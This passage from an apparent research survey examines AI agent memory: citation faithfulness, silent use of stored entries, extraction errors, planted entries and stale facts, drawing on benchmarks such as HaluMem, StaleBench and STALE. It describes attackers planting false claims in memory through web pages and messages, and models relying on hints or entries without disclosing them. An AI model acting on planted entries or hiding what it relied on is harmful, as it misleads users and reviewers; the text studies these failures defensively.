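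Wallat and colleagues summarise their result by saying that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. I think this overstates it, because 57% is how often the model cited the passage with the planted words in one condition, and ordinary contexts don't contain planted phrases. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more innocent reading of their own result, since they had told the model to answer from the passages and the passage it cited did contain the planted words. They did not check by hand how often that reading fits.

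Agents may make the same mistake with memories, since many entries can share words. For example, an agent might cite a colleague's complaint that port 5433 was slow instead of the configuration note. The number would match, but the user would get a worse source. Answers from training should be rarer for private facts, because the training text wouldn't include the fact that this staging database uses 5433. Neither study tested memory entries, so both points are guesses.

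Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and the tests would very probably have detected an improvement of about 7 percentage points. One was 3 points worse on the web questions. Rewarding correct answers therefore doesn't appear to produce faithful citations.

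### Whether requiring citations makes answers more accurate

A citation rule could plausibly make answers more accurate, because the agent has to find an entry before it can cite one. It may decline to answer when it finds none, and a reviewer can open the citation and catch a mistake.

Requiring citations can improve an answer only if it leads the model to search or reread its notes before it starts writing. A language model writes from left to right, and in the format that Chuang and colleagues use, each citation comes after its statement, when the statement is already fixed. Codex places its citations even later, at the end of the reply.

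One *SelfCite* experiment shows that citations can improve without the answers becoming more accurate. For each statement, *SelfCite* sampled up to ten possible citations and kept the one with the highest combined drop and hold. Average citation F1 rose from 73.8 to 77.5. The statements did not change, so the answers were exactly as accurate as before.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared systems that cite while writing with systems that add citations to a finished draft, mostly using Llama-3.1-8B. Human raters gave full marks for "answer correctness" to 69% of answers when the system cited while writing and 78% when it cited afterwards. They found invented citations or citations to sources outside the collection in 41% and 37% of cases, respectively.

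"Answer correctness" here means that the cited sources back every claim, so this is evidence about support rather than accuracy. The systems also differed in more than when they cited, and all of them cited something. Wallat and colleagues point out that citations are unfaithful by design when a separate search adds sources to a finished answer. A memory system built this way could find a matching entry for nearly every claim without showing which entry the agent had used.

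Naboulsi's main experiment comes closest to directly testing whether requiring citations makes models decline to answer. It gave twelve open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. A third of the questions had no correct source to cite. Each model received the same questions under different prompts and had no documents to consult.

Nine of the models had been through post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions. Under a neutral prompt, 34% of their answers contained at least one citation that was invented or did not support the claim. When the prompt asked for at least two citations, this rose to 74% (57% under the scoring procedure Naboulsi registered in advance). A prompt that asked for a long answer without mentioning sources had a much smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the rise. For the three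 base models, which had no post-training, the rate fell from 9% to under 1%, but they seldom cited anything.

Asking for citations also failed to make the models hold back. Across all twelve, 68% of answers contained a citation under the neutral prompt and 67% when the prompt asked for citations, while the average number of citations per answer rose from 0.87 to 1.48. The models did hold back when another prompt told them that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation. Under that prompt, only 32% of answers contained a citation.

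An agent with a memory store is in a better position, because it has real entries to cite and a program can reject invented ones. But when its search finds nothing and the prompt still requires a source, its situation resembles the experiment. A citation rule should therefore explicitly allow the agent to say that no entry exists.

Khan and Bhuyan's prompt allowed the models to answer "I don't know", and they did so for between 15% and 52% of questions, depending on model and dataset. The prompt also required a citation for every sentence and limited the models to five passages. The study didn't test a version without the citation requirement, so it's unclear how much of the abstaining that requirement caused.

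Yeginbergen and colleagues found slight evidence against the rule. On yes-or-no questions, models often left out the citation, and their scores looked better as a result. The advantage vanished once the researchers enforced citations. This doesn't support the idea that citing improves answers, though it doesn't show that citing harmed them either.

No published experiment on agent memory appears to compare the same agent with and without a citation rule. Zhu and Wu report that their system answered 95.6% of questions correctly on LongMemEval and 93.6% on LoCoMo, two tests of memory for long conversations. The citation lock may have contributed to these high scores, but they did not test the system without it. They removed only one or another search method for comparison, which lowered the score by between 1.2 and 1.8 points.

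The idea that citing makes an agent look more carefully has not been tested for memory. A simple test would be to delete the citation paragraph from Codex's public memory prompt, give both versions the same tasks and count the wrong answers. The evidence on abstaining comes from models without any notes. The benefit from review depends on whether anyone opens the citation.

### Silent use of memory

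An agent uses memory silently when it relies on an entry without citing it. Silent use is harder to review than a wrong citation because it gives the reviewer no entry to inspect.

Citation recall should fall when this happens, but calculating it requires knowing which claims came from memory. In the table of four claims, the one about Tuesday deployments lowered recall because it was stipulated in the example that the claim came from memory. A reviewer who has only the answer can't tell where the claim came from. The agent may have read the schedule in a file a minute earlier, in which case the claim didn't need a memory citation.

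If the software logs which entries the agent opened during a session, the reviewer can list those it opened but did not cite ($O \setminus C$ in Zhu and Wu's notation). The agent either read each of these and set it aside or used it without citing it. The list is less helpful for entries that the software inserts at the start of every session, as GitHub Copilot does, because they are in the context whether or not the agent needs them.

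A reviewer can narrow the list further by applying the removal test to the whole context. ContextCite, an earlier method that Chuang and colleagues use for comparison, reruns the model many times with random parts of the context missing and estimates how much each part affected a statement. With Llama-3.1-8B, it reached an average citation F1 of 64.3 after 32 runs and 68.9 after 256. The same model scored 19.7 when it followed instructions to cite. This suggests that reruns can uncover sources that a small model fails to name. However, the F1 score measures whether the sources support the statement, so it doesn't confirm that the model used them. Hundreds of reruns per answer would be far too slow for everyday use, but a company could do them for a sample of answers.

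How often agents use memories without citing them is unknown. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises experiments in which models relied on hints in the prompt but left them out of their explanations. It also reports that newer reasoning models seldom mentioned hints that had clearly influenced them. A memory entry is in the prompt much like a hint, but the comparison is loose because an agent explicitly told to cite its notes may disclose more.

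Silent use of a memory is hardest to notice when the memory affects what the agent does. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that a memory can support a claim, shape a plan or fill in a tool argument. Suppose a user asks the agent to copy some test data into the staging database. The agent takes port 5433 from its notes, connects to whatever service is now listening on that port, and reports "The data has been copied." The report doesn't mention a port, so a rule that covers only recalled claims in the answer would not require a citation.

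Codex's rule is better suited to this case because it requires a citation whenever the agent used a relevant memory file, regardless of what the reply says. It still relies on the model to report that use. The debugging agent that wrongly learned to avoid an outside service is harder to catch, because the memory entry's only effect is that the agent doesn't call the service. The log contains no failed request to investigate, so a reviewer has to ask why the agent took a different route.

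## Memories that were wrong when written

In a variant of the port example, the entry of 3 March was never true. The agent lacks permission to open the configuration file that day. It knows that the analytics database uses port 5432, guesses that the staging database uses the next number, and saves "Staging database: port 5433". The real port has always been 5440. On 2 May a user asks for the port, and the agent answers "5433", citing the entry.

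The citation is accurate and faithful, but a user who follows it finds the guess, which now looks like any other fact. The entry's date doesn't help, because the number was already wrong when the entry was written on 3 March.

### Extraction that invents or omits

Chen and colleagues built HaluMem to measure separately how well memory systems extract facts, update them and answer questions from them. They invented 20 users whose jobs, health and tastes change over the years, generated long conversations between these users and an assistant, and labelled nearly 15,000 pieces of information in the conversations. They also included traps, in which the assistant says something false about the user and the user doesn't correct it. As with the guessed port, only the assistant made the claim.

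After each session, GPT-4o compared the system's entries with the labels. It also answered 3,467 questions from the entries that each system retrieved, and graded those answers. These are the results for the shorter version of the test, with about 160,000 tokens of conversation per user:

| System | Labelled facts stored | Stored entries that were accurate | Traps stored as memories | Updates made correctly | Answers right / wrong / missing |
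|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 43% | 61% | 43% | 26% | 53% / 19% / 28% |
| Memobase | 15% | 32% | 19% | 5% | 35% / 30% / 35% |
| MemOS | 74% | 60% | 55% | 62% | 67% / 15% / 18% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 61% | 48% | 16% | 54% / 22% / 24% |
| Zep | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | 47% | 55% / 22% / 23% |

Many of the errors came from extraction. Entries that matched a labelled fact were right about 86% to 92% of the time, so most of the inaccurate entries were extra material that matched no labelled fact. MemOS stored the most real facts but also the most traps. In the longer version, which adds irrelevant conversation up to a million tokens per user, Mem0 left out 88% of the traps, but only because it stored almost nothing (3% of the labelled facts).

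When updating memories, the systems introduced a wrong value in at most about 1% of cases, but they missed between 37% and 94% of the updates. Chen and colleagues caution against being reassured by the 1% figure, because a system that never stored the old fact has nothing to update.

The conversations are synthetic, and GPT-4o both wrote the answers and judged them. Several of the researchers also worked on MemOS, the system that scored best. These are reasons for some caution about the ranking, but they less easily explain why extraction accuracy was poor across all the systems.

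Invented claims also appear in entries made from real text. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) had a model extract memories from old business emails, then labelled 101 of them without knowing which ones an automatic check had flagged. He found 29 bad entries, of which 27 contained wrong, invented or inferred claims and two had lost a caveat. For example, an email asked Lynn and Steve whether the logistics department could build a report, and the model stored that Lynn works with Steve in logistics. Kwon was the only labeller in this pilot, and he gave the same label only 70% of the time on a second pass. He also deliberately sampled many flagged entries, so 29 of 101 is not an estimate of how often extraction fails.

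### Summaries that drop the caveat

Lost caveats matter much more in conversations that contain hearsay. Kwon examined 20 bad entries from conversations he had constructed around hearsay, and 11 had lost a qualification. In another test he told mem0, "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg." It stored that Alice "was promoted to admin around late July or early August 2026". The entry presented the rumour as fact and added a date that wasn't in the remark. Readers can notice when an entry lacks a date such as "as of March", but they may mistake an invented date for evidence.

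Omitting a word like "probably" from a memory can change what an agent does. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon gave five models a false note about Alice's access rights. When the note said without qualification that she was an administrator, every model granted 81% of her requests, none of which she was entitled to make. When the note said she was "probably" an administrator, two models granted none and the other three granted between 24% and 40%. In a related test, telling the model that extracted the memories to preserve the speaker's uncertainty reduced wrong grants from 45% to 10%. But agents still acted on statements the speaker had made confidently.

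Zhan and colleagues measured how claims gain more authority in memory than their sources justify. They used 50 customer-service conversations to make 350 pairs. Both versions in a pair contain the same claim, but in one the user states it, and in the other it comes from a source that can't establish it, such as an outside report or the assistant's own suggestion. A sound memory system should store the two differently.

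Of their 49 combinations of model and instructions, the only one that never upgraded a claim had omitted all 350 claims from the weaker sources. To see what happens when a model does keep such claims, Zhan and colleagues compared three sets of instructions across seven models:

| Instructions for writing memories | Weak-source claims stored | Weak-source claims stored with too much standing |
|---|---|---|
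| Keep what seems durable and useful | 25.3% | 21.6% |
| Keep this particular claim | 83.5% | 55.8% |
| Keep this claim, with its speaker, uncertainty and any endorsement | 82.5% | 9.9% |

The last row shows that a better instruction prevents most of the loss, but about one in eight stored claims were still given more authority than their sources justified.

These results concern whether an agent has permission to act, not whether a memory is true. A third party's report that the user lives in Seattle may be correct, but it doesn't entitle an agent to change the user's profile. The study is still relevant to the guessed port, because the same loss of context turns an agent's guess into a statement of fact.

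### Good entries that rewriting corrupts

An agent can also write a correct entry and spoil it later. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, using ARC-AGI puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few example grids. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 always solved without memory, gave the model the correct solutions, and had it write reusable lessons from them.

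When the model wrote its lessons from all the solutions in one pass, it kept solving every puzzle. When it revised them after each puzzle, it solved just over half by the tenth round. (The results show that it solved 54%, although the abstract gives this as the share it failed.) In a larger test with 33 puzzles and ten runs, the average share solved also fell, from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of revision.

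Zhang and colleagues then varied what the model could do when it updated its lessons:

| Method of updating | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Edit earlier lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but never edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the original records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

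Early mistakes that influenced later lessons seem to have done more harm here than editing in place, which the paper describes as the most damaging single step. In the table, forbidding edits recovered about 7 points, and hiding the earlier lessons recovered another 20. No method of writing lessons did as well as keeping the original records.

The decline also occurred with stronger models. Zhang and colleagues gave a coding agent full control of its memory and ran it with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Accuracy rose at first with all four, then fell. With GPT-5.5, it was 78% without memory, peaked at 80%, and ended at 68%.

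Zhang and colleagues found that rewriting a lesson can remove the conditions under which it applies. This could also happen to a fact such as a port number, though a port number is simpler than a lesson about puzzles and leaves less to reinterpret. If a merge shortens "Staging database: port 5433" to "Database: port 5433", an agent might use the number for the live database. Codex's background merge could make this mistake, though no published test shows how often it does.

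### Entries that someone else planted

False entries can come from text other people wrote, as well as from the agent's own mistakes. An agent reads web pages, documents and messages, and its memory software may save claims from them. Someone who wants to plant a false claim in the agent's memory can try to put it in that text. Zhan and colleagues cite earlier work in which planted entries persisted across sessions and influenced later actions.

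The software may record an outsider's remark as an ordinary fact about the project, so the attacker doesn't have to write an instruction or imitate the user. Such an entry is harder to catch than the ones GitHub planted, which were detected through their citations.

Naming a source in a memory's text is weak protection because an attacker can write the same text. In Kwon's access test, a false note attributed to the "system of record" led to as many wrong grants as one with no source.

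### Following the entry back to its source

The remedy is an evidence citation to the original record. If the entry about port 5433 links to the full log of 3 March, the user or the agent can see that the agent never opened the configuration file and had only assumed the port was 5433. A link to a summary of the session is less reliable, because the summary may also have dropped the word "probably".

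The entry should also show what kind of source it has, so that readers know what to look for in the record:

| How the agent got the number | Mark on the entry | What the evidence citation leads to |
|---|---|---|
| It read the configuration file | Observed | The file and line, and the tool result in the session log |
| The user mentioned it | Told by the user | The message, with any "I think" still in it |
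| It reasoned from another database's port | Inferred | The agent's reasoning and the fact it started from |

Zhan and colleagues provide some evidence that such marks help. They gave seven models a stored claim and a task that depended on it. With the bare claim, the models completed the task in 50.3% of cases where the source didn't permit it and 49.4% of cases where it did. Wording that named the source lowered the rate for unpermitted tasks to 40.5%. Adding a correct label as a separate field lowered it to 2.7%, while the models still completed 53.9% of permitted tasks.

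The labels also worked when software assigned them. A model picked out the message that supported each entry, and a fixed rule set the label according to whether that message came from the user, the assistant or a tool. Forbidden actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, and permitted ones stayed about the same (139 and 140). These labels are harder to fake than a source named in the text, because whoever wrote a web page can't change that it arrived through a tool.

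However, the labels in this experiment would be a poor guide to whether a port number is correct. They give the user's statements the most authority and tool results the least. That order makes sense for deciding what the user wants, but it would rank the agent's own guess about the port above the configuration file. "Observed" can also mislead, because an agent that reads a web page about the port has observed only the page.

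Marks also have to survive compression. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote 60 claims either with a remark in brackets, such as "(unconfirmed)", or with separate fields for the claim, source, certainty and date. Models then had to compress eight notes into 25 words or fewer. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the qualification 30% of the time with fields and 14% with brackets, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it 56% and 41% of the time. Fields helped, but both models still often dropped the qualification under this much compression. It would be safer for the software to store the mark outside the text that the model rewrites.

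Other researchers have built the link to the evidence into the memory system itself. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that separates raw evidence, search cues and claims, and lets the agent treat only supported claims as facts. The paper reports better results than existing memory systems on two tests of long conversations. *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that links summaries to a log that nobody can alter, and opens the log only when the summary seems insufficient. Compared with always using the log, this processed 54.1% fewer input tokens and answered 85.1% of questions correctly, down from 87.3%.

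That saving depends on the agent recognising when a summary isn't enough. If a summary omitted the port, the agent would probably check the log, but "Staging database: port 5433" looks like a complete answer. The agent could therefore accept the guess even though the record that exposes it is one step away. Whether agents follow evidence links in practice is a separate problem.

Software can also compare an entry with its source before saving it, when the source is still available. The program Kwon released with *FACTWASH* uses word lists to detect lost caveats. In one set of 44 entries, it caught 19 of the 20 misleading ones, and about one in four of its warnings was a false alarm. Two language models caught only 6 and 10 of the same 20, often missing the others because they rated the core fact as preserved. With unfamiliar phrasing, the word lists caught only 29% of misleading entries.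 Invented claims were even harder to catch, and a separate model-based check found only 8 of the 27 in the email test.

### When the original record is missing or wrong

The original record may be missing. A company may delete session logs after a few weeks to protect privacy or save space, or the user may have given the port in a call that nobody recorded. Without the log of 3 March, nobody can tell whether the entry came from a guess or a careful reading of the file. Kwon's program reports entries it can't match to a source as uncheckable, which is better than letting them pass. An agent could also treat an entry with a dead link as uncheckable, and look for the port somewhere else before relying on it.

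A surviving record may be wrong. If the user misremembered the port and told the agent "5433", the evidence citation leads to a message with that number. The entry matches its source and is correctly marked "told by the user", but the mark can at most suggest who might have made the mistake.

Catching this error requires a second source that doesn't depend on the first. In another of Kwon's access tests, memory wrongly listed Alice as an administrator, while a staff directory gave her real status. All three models decided every request correctly once they had access to the directory. Kwon had made sure the directory was correct, so the test shows that a reliable second source helps, but not how to find one. To check the port, the agent could try to connect to the staging database and confirm which database it reached.

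An agent's memory can easily produce two entries that agree but are not independent. After the agent answers "5433" on 2 May, the software may extract a new entry from that session. The store then contains two entries giving 5433, with different dates and evidence citations. But the agent took the number it gave on 2 May from the 3 March entry, so both entries rest on the same guess.

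## How facts in memory go stale unnoticed

In the original version of the port example, the agent recorded port 5433 correctly on 3 March, and the entry became false when a colleague moved the database on 12 April. If $w$ is the time of writing and $u$ the time of use, the claim $c$ in an entry is stale when

$$c \text{ is true at } w \quad \text{and} \quad c \text{ is false at } u$$

A guessed port number that was never right fails the first condition. Checking the session log of 3 March would reveal the guess, but a stale entry would match the log.

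A retrieval miss is a separate problem from a stale entry. Memory may hold a correct entry about the staging database while the search returns one about the analytics database. A better search fixes that, but it may not help with a stale entry, because the stale entry can be the closest match to the question.

The definition does not use the entry's age, $u - w$. An entry that names a company's founder can still be correct after ten years, whereas a note about port 5433 from the evening of 11 April was stale the next day. A stale entry can also become correct again without anyone editing it, if the colleague moves the database back. Staleness also depends on the question, since 5433 is still the right answer to "Which port did staging use in March?"

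An agent can miss a change in three situations:

- The new value is also in memory. A second entry, from 20 April, gives port 5440, but the agent answers from the entry of 3 March.
- Another event implies the change. One entry records that the user goes to a gym in Leeds every Tuesday, and a later one that the user has moved to Lisbon. No entry mentions that the gym routine has ended.
- The change happened outside the agent's view. The colleague's edit of 12 April is an example.

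If memory contains the new port or the move to Lisbon, the agent can find the problem by reading its own entries carefully. To find a change it never saw, such as the colleague's edit, it always has to check the current source.

### When the new value is also in memory

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this situation with 892 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as a player's team or a company's owner. The facts came from Wikidata, a public database; 424 were used for tuning and 468 for the reported results. The versions of each fact were added to the store in the order they became true. For example, the store might contain "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and later "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies", and the question asks which team Sagan plays for now.

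A similarity search ranks entries by how closely they resemble the question. Both sentences about Sagan resemble it about equally, so their order is close to chance. Plain similarity search put an outdated version first for 53.0% of the questions, the current version for 46.4%, and the wrong fact for 0.6%. Nearly all its errors were therefore outdated versions of the right fact.

Murshed tried sorting the two closest matches by date, with the newer one first, which raised first-place accuracy to 92.5%. The method worked for 96.7% of facts with two versions but only 53.3% of the 45 facts with three or more, since the newest version may not be among the two closest matches. Sorting also left the old versions in the context, where the model could still read them.

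Murshed then gave the top five results to two models and asked them the same questions, without showing any dates:

| How the system returned the facts | Current version in first place | Current and old versions both in top five | Qwen2.5-14B correct | GLM-4.6 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 46.4% | 97.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% |
| Similarity search, then sorting by date | 92.5% | 97.4% | 32.9% | 67.7% |
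| New version overwrites the old one | 97.2% | 0% | 97.9% | 97.4% |

Sorting by date doubled the share of questions with the right entry on top, but it made Qwen2.5-14B considerably less accurate and GLM-4.6 only slightly more accurate. When Murshed reversed the order of the five results, Qwen2.5-14B did better with date sorting than without it. This suggests the model tended to use whichever version came later in its context.

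A tighter comparison used two memory systems that returned the same top result for all 468 questions, but only one included old versions of facts among the lower results. Qwen2.5-14B answered 32.7% of questions correctly with the old versions present and 98.3% without them. For GLM-4.6, the figures were 68.4% and 97.9%. Only the lower results differed, so the old versions must have caused the gap. The gap nearly vanished when Murshed showed the year of each fact. The next section covers how far dates and labels help more generally.

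Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, asked whether an outdated statement does more harm than other extra text. They used numbered statements and told the models that a higher number replaces a lower one. For each of 74 questions, they prepared two sets of four statements. One set contained the newest statement and three unrelated ones. In the other, they replaced one of the unrelated statements with the outdated one.

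Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B answered every question correctly when the newest statement appeared with only unrelated ones. When the outdated statement was present, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 new errors, the model gave the old value, even though the correction was in its context and the prompt explained which statement to trust.

The size of this effect may be different for port numbers. The updates in the test were invented and often contradicted well-known facts. In one example, an early statement correctly named Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one replaced him with Thomas Kyd. The models may have preferred Beaumarchais because of their training, not because they confused the order of the statements. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge this, and they tested only two models from one family. This is less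 of a concern for StaleBench because both versions of each fact were true in their time.

### Why a citation to the old version looks correct

Neither experiment asked for citations, but suppose the model answers "Bora-Hansgrohe" and cites the entry about that team. The citation can pass the tests of existence, support and faithfulness even though the entry is out of date. A reviewer who opens the citation sees only the old entry, not the newer one about TotalEnergies a few lines away in the same context.

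A reviewer could catch this error by searching the store for later entries about the same fact. Software could do this automatically before the agent answers, but it would have to recognise when two entries concern the same fact, which is difficult. When Murshed's later statements used short forms such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard, first-place accuracy fell from 97.2% to 16.9% for a system that overwrote entries by matching exact names, and from 85.9% to 51.3% for one that matched entries by similarity. The same problem could arise in a project's notes if they refer to one database as "the staging database", "staging DB" and "the test copy".

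Overwriting also fails when outdated information arrives late. An agent might record port 5440 on 20 April and then, on 21 April, process a message from March that mentions 5433. If it keeps whichever value arrived last, it replaces the right port with the wrong one. Murshed simulated this by delivering the last two versions of half the facts in the wrong order, and first-place accuracy fell from 97.2% to 48.6%. The context no longer contained two conflicting versions, so a reader would see no sign of the error. Overwriting only when the incoming fact had a later date avoided the loss, provided the dates were right.

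Memory products handle old versions of a fact differently, as Murshed found in a smaller test with 150 facts. Version 2.0.11 of Mem0 turned 329 statements into 857 entries and updated none of them, although an older release had updated entries as new statements arrived. Graphiti, the open-source engine behind the memory product Zep, marked most replaced facts as no longer valid, but its default search ignored these marks. That search put the current version first for 34.7% of the questions. When Murshed moved the entries not marked as invalid to the top, this rose to 83.3%.

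### When another event implies the change

An agent that knows about the move to Lisbon has to infer that the gym routine in Leeds has ended. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls this an implicit conflict, in which a later remark invalidates an earlier belief without explicitly contradicting it. Some of the paper's conflicts concern a single attribute, such as when a user who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In others, a change in one attribute affects another, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg.

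The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, which human experts reviewed and edited. Each places the old and new remarks in a long history of up to 150,000 tokens, mostly about other subjects. A model then faces three separate queries, which makes 1,200 in total. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 55.2% of them correctly:

| Type of query | Example | Both remarks concern one attribute | A change in one attribute affects another |
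|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question about the old belief | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| Request that assumes the old belief | Since the user cycles every day, plan the bike's maintenance | 30% | 14% |
| Ordinary request that mentions neither remark | Suggest a commute plan for this week | 71% | 55% |

Requests that assumed the old belief were by far the hardest. GPT-5.4 handled only 2% of them correctly, and many systems scored zero on at least one of the two kinds of conflict. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually identified an outdated belief when asked about it directly, but often accepted the belief when a user took it for granted.

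Users often make such assumptions. For example, someone might ask the agent to "write a script that connects to staging on port 5433" after learning the port number from one of the agent's earlier answers.

LightMem, the best of five existing memory systems in the test, retrieved the newer remark for 77.5% of the requests that assumed the old belief, but even then its final answer was wrong 99% of the time. The problem began when LightMem stored the newer remark. Its search for related entries found the old one in 60.5% of cases, but it judged that only 3.3% of those old entries needed an update.

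Chao and colleagues also built a prototype, CUPMem, that decides which old entries to retire when new information arrives. With GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model than Gemini 3.1 Pro, it scored 68.0% overall and handled at least 75% of the requests that assumed an old belief. It did worse than Gemini on ordinary requests, at 32% and 43%. These results are promising, although the researchers designed both the system and the test.

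Some of the benchmark's expected answers are debatable. In one scenario, a user who lived in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot and complains about relentless dry heat. The expected conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but they might be on holiday, so an agent could reasonably ask where they are now instead of dropping the old belief. Another language model graded the tested models' answers, and its grades agreed with human judgments 95.8% of the time. The tested models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better.

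### When other entries depend on the changed fact

A single change can make several entries stale. Suppose that in March the agent used the port entry to write two more notes: "The firewall lets the build server reach the staging database" and "The nightly tests can run against staging". The firewall opens only port 5433, so both notes became false when the database moved, although neither contains a port number. If the agent corrects the port entry on 2 May, both notes stay in memory uncorrected. An agent could then cite the note about the nightly tests accurately, but the citation wouldn't show the user that the claim depended on a port.

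Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe a memory system that follows such dependencies. In one of their examples, a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, which casts doubt on stored restaurant suggestions and assumptions about commuting. In another, a hotel sells out, which undermines a claim that relied on its availability and then a decision that used the claim. The system links each entry to those that depend on it and gives every entry one of four states:

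- Active entries can support a current answer.
- Entries that need verification depend on something that has changed.
- Historical entries serve mainly for questions about the past.
- Superseded entries contain a value that newer evidence has replaced.

When a fact changes, the system marks the old entry as superseded and follows its links to other entries. In the hotel example, it then marks the claim as needing verification and the decision as historical. An entry that only resembles the changed one stays active. The system deletes nothing, so it can still answer questions about the past. PACMI answered all historical questions correctly, compared with 42% for a method that rewrote entries in place.

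On 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors and the best rival made 29. Most of this advantage came from a step that checks whether the question assumes an outdated fact. Of the 100 questions that did, PACMI got 3 wrong with this step and 50 wrong without it. Removing the step that follows dependencies raised total errors from 3 to 11, which could plausibly be due to chance ($p = 0.057$). Each case had only six earlier entries, so the answering model usually saw the new evidence anyway. Following dependencies might matter more in a store with thousands of entries, but this test did not include one.

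The researchers also supplied the links between entries. In practice, the software has to find these links itself, and entries on the same topic don't always depend on each other. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), a later conversation about train travel doesn't affect an itinerary, but a change of destination can invalidate it.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, had a model look for the links itself. Their system, StateGraph, tests each possible link with a counterfactual question: if the first entry were no longer valid and all the other evidence stayed the same, would the second still hold? Applied to the port, the test gives these results:

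| Other entry | Does it survive without port 5433? | What StateGraph would do after the move |
|---|---|---|
| The build server can reach the staging database | No | Mark it stale, unless other current evidence supports it |
| The nightly tests probably run against staging | Unclear | Mark it uncertain |
| The staging database runs PostgreSQL | Yes | Leave it alone |

Other evidence can still support an entry after its original basis is gone. For example, the first entry in the table still holds if a log shows that the build server connected on 30 April.

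Without the counterfactual question, the share of entries that StateGraph wrongly retired rose from 5.2% to 19.0%. StateGraph also handled longer chains better than competing systems. Its F1 score for finding affected entries fell from 82.7% when they were one step from the change to 75.1% at three steps or more, while the score for the researchers' own version of CUPMem fell from 75.8% to 49.1%. The benchmark has only 50 cases, which the researchers wrote themselves, and they ran no significance tests. StateGraph's search for possible links found only 62.5% of the real ones.

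Other work points to the same weakness in systems that examine one entry at a time. *ConvMemory v3* (2026) reports a test on artificial chains of two to four entries. One-step checks caught only 6% to 11% of the entries that a change had made invalid, while following learned links caught 68% to 80%. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) points out that Zep invalidates links one at a time, so when a deadline changes, it does not recheck the meetings planned around the old one.

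Some models sensibly handle entries that depend on a changed fact without a special system. *MEME* (2026) describes a software project that moved to a different cloud provider. Claude Opus 4.7 removed the settings tied to the old provider from its memory file and noted that they needed confirmation, whereas GPT-4.1-mini and GLM-5.1 left such settings in place. Removal can be a mistake, since some settings may work equally well with the new provider. *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?* (2026) therefore treats a link to a changed fact as a reason to review an entry, not as proof that it is wrong.

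Evidence citations could provide some of these links with little extra work. If the note about the firewall cites the port entry as its source, software can find the note as soon as the port entry changes. This works only for dependencies that the agent recorded. A user's favourite café may depend on where they live, but an agent is unlikely to cite the home address when it saves the café's name.

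### When the change happened outside the agent's view

All these methods begin with new information that has reached the agent. On 2 May, no such information exists. Compare two versions of that day, one in which the colleague has moved the database and one in which they have not. The entries and the user's question are identical in both. Unless the agent looks at something else, it will answer "5433" with the same probability $p$ in both versions, and "5440" with the same probability $q$. Its chances of being right are therefore

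$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{moved}) + \Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{not moved}) = q + p \leq 1$$

An agent that always trusts its memory entry for a port is right only if the port has not changed since the entry was written. A better model cannot solve this problem by reasoning longer about the same text. It could estimate that ports seldom change, or decline to answer, but only the configuration file or another current source can show whether this port has changed.

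Even a newer entry needs checking. If memory also contains port 5440 from 20 April, sorting by date will rank it above 5433, but the colleague may have moved the database again on 25 April. A system could score perfectly on STALE and StaleBench and still give the wrong port, because in both tests the new evidence is where the system can find it.

*GLOVE* (2026) criticises existing agents for judging a memory's validity mainly by its consistency with their other memories. This method can mislead an agent after a change it didn't see. The entries about the port, the firewall and the nightly tests agree with each other because they all describe the project as it was in March. If the agent opens the configuration file and finds 5440, the new value will look suspect because it conflicts with those entries.

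*When Memory Lies* (2026) gives an agent outdated notes about a small grid of safe squares and holes. The researchers generate the notes from the original grid, then swap some of the squares and leave the notes unchanged. The model compares the notes with a fresh description or picture of the grid before it moves. Some squares change before the agent sets out and others while it is on its way, when the fresh view may itself be out of date. A port number can go out of date in the same way, but more slowly. If the agent reads the configuration file at nine in the morning and a colleague moves the database at noon, an answer based on the morning's check will be out of date that afternoon.

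## Whether dates and labels make models more careful

Before a model reads a memory entry, the agent's software can mark it with a date, a heading that identifies the text as an old note, the source of the fact, or a status such as "unconfirmed". Claude Code's age notice is one example. Such marks take little effort to add, but they help only if they change the model's answers.

Dates greatly improve accuracy in some tests. In Murshed's test, showing the year of each fact raised accuracy from 32.7% to 98.3% with Qwen2.5-14B and from 68.4% to 95.7% with GLM-4.6, almost as much as deleting the old versions did. *Concept-Grounded Attention* (2026) reports smaller gains of 17 to 25 percentage points from adding dates for three large models.

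The dates in Murshed's test were correct, but a real memory system may supply wrong dates or none. Murshed found that neither tested version of Mem0 returns the time from which a fact was valid, so an agent that relies on Mem0's output can't show the model that date.

### How often small models follow a stale note

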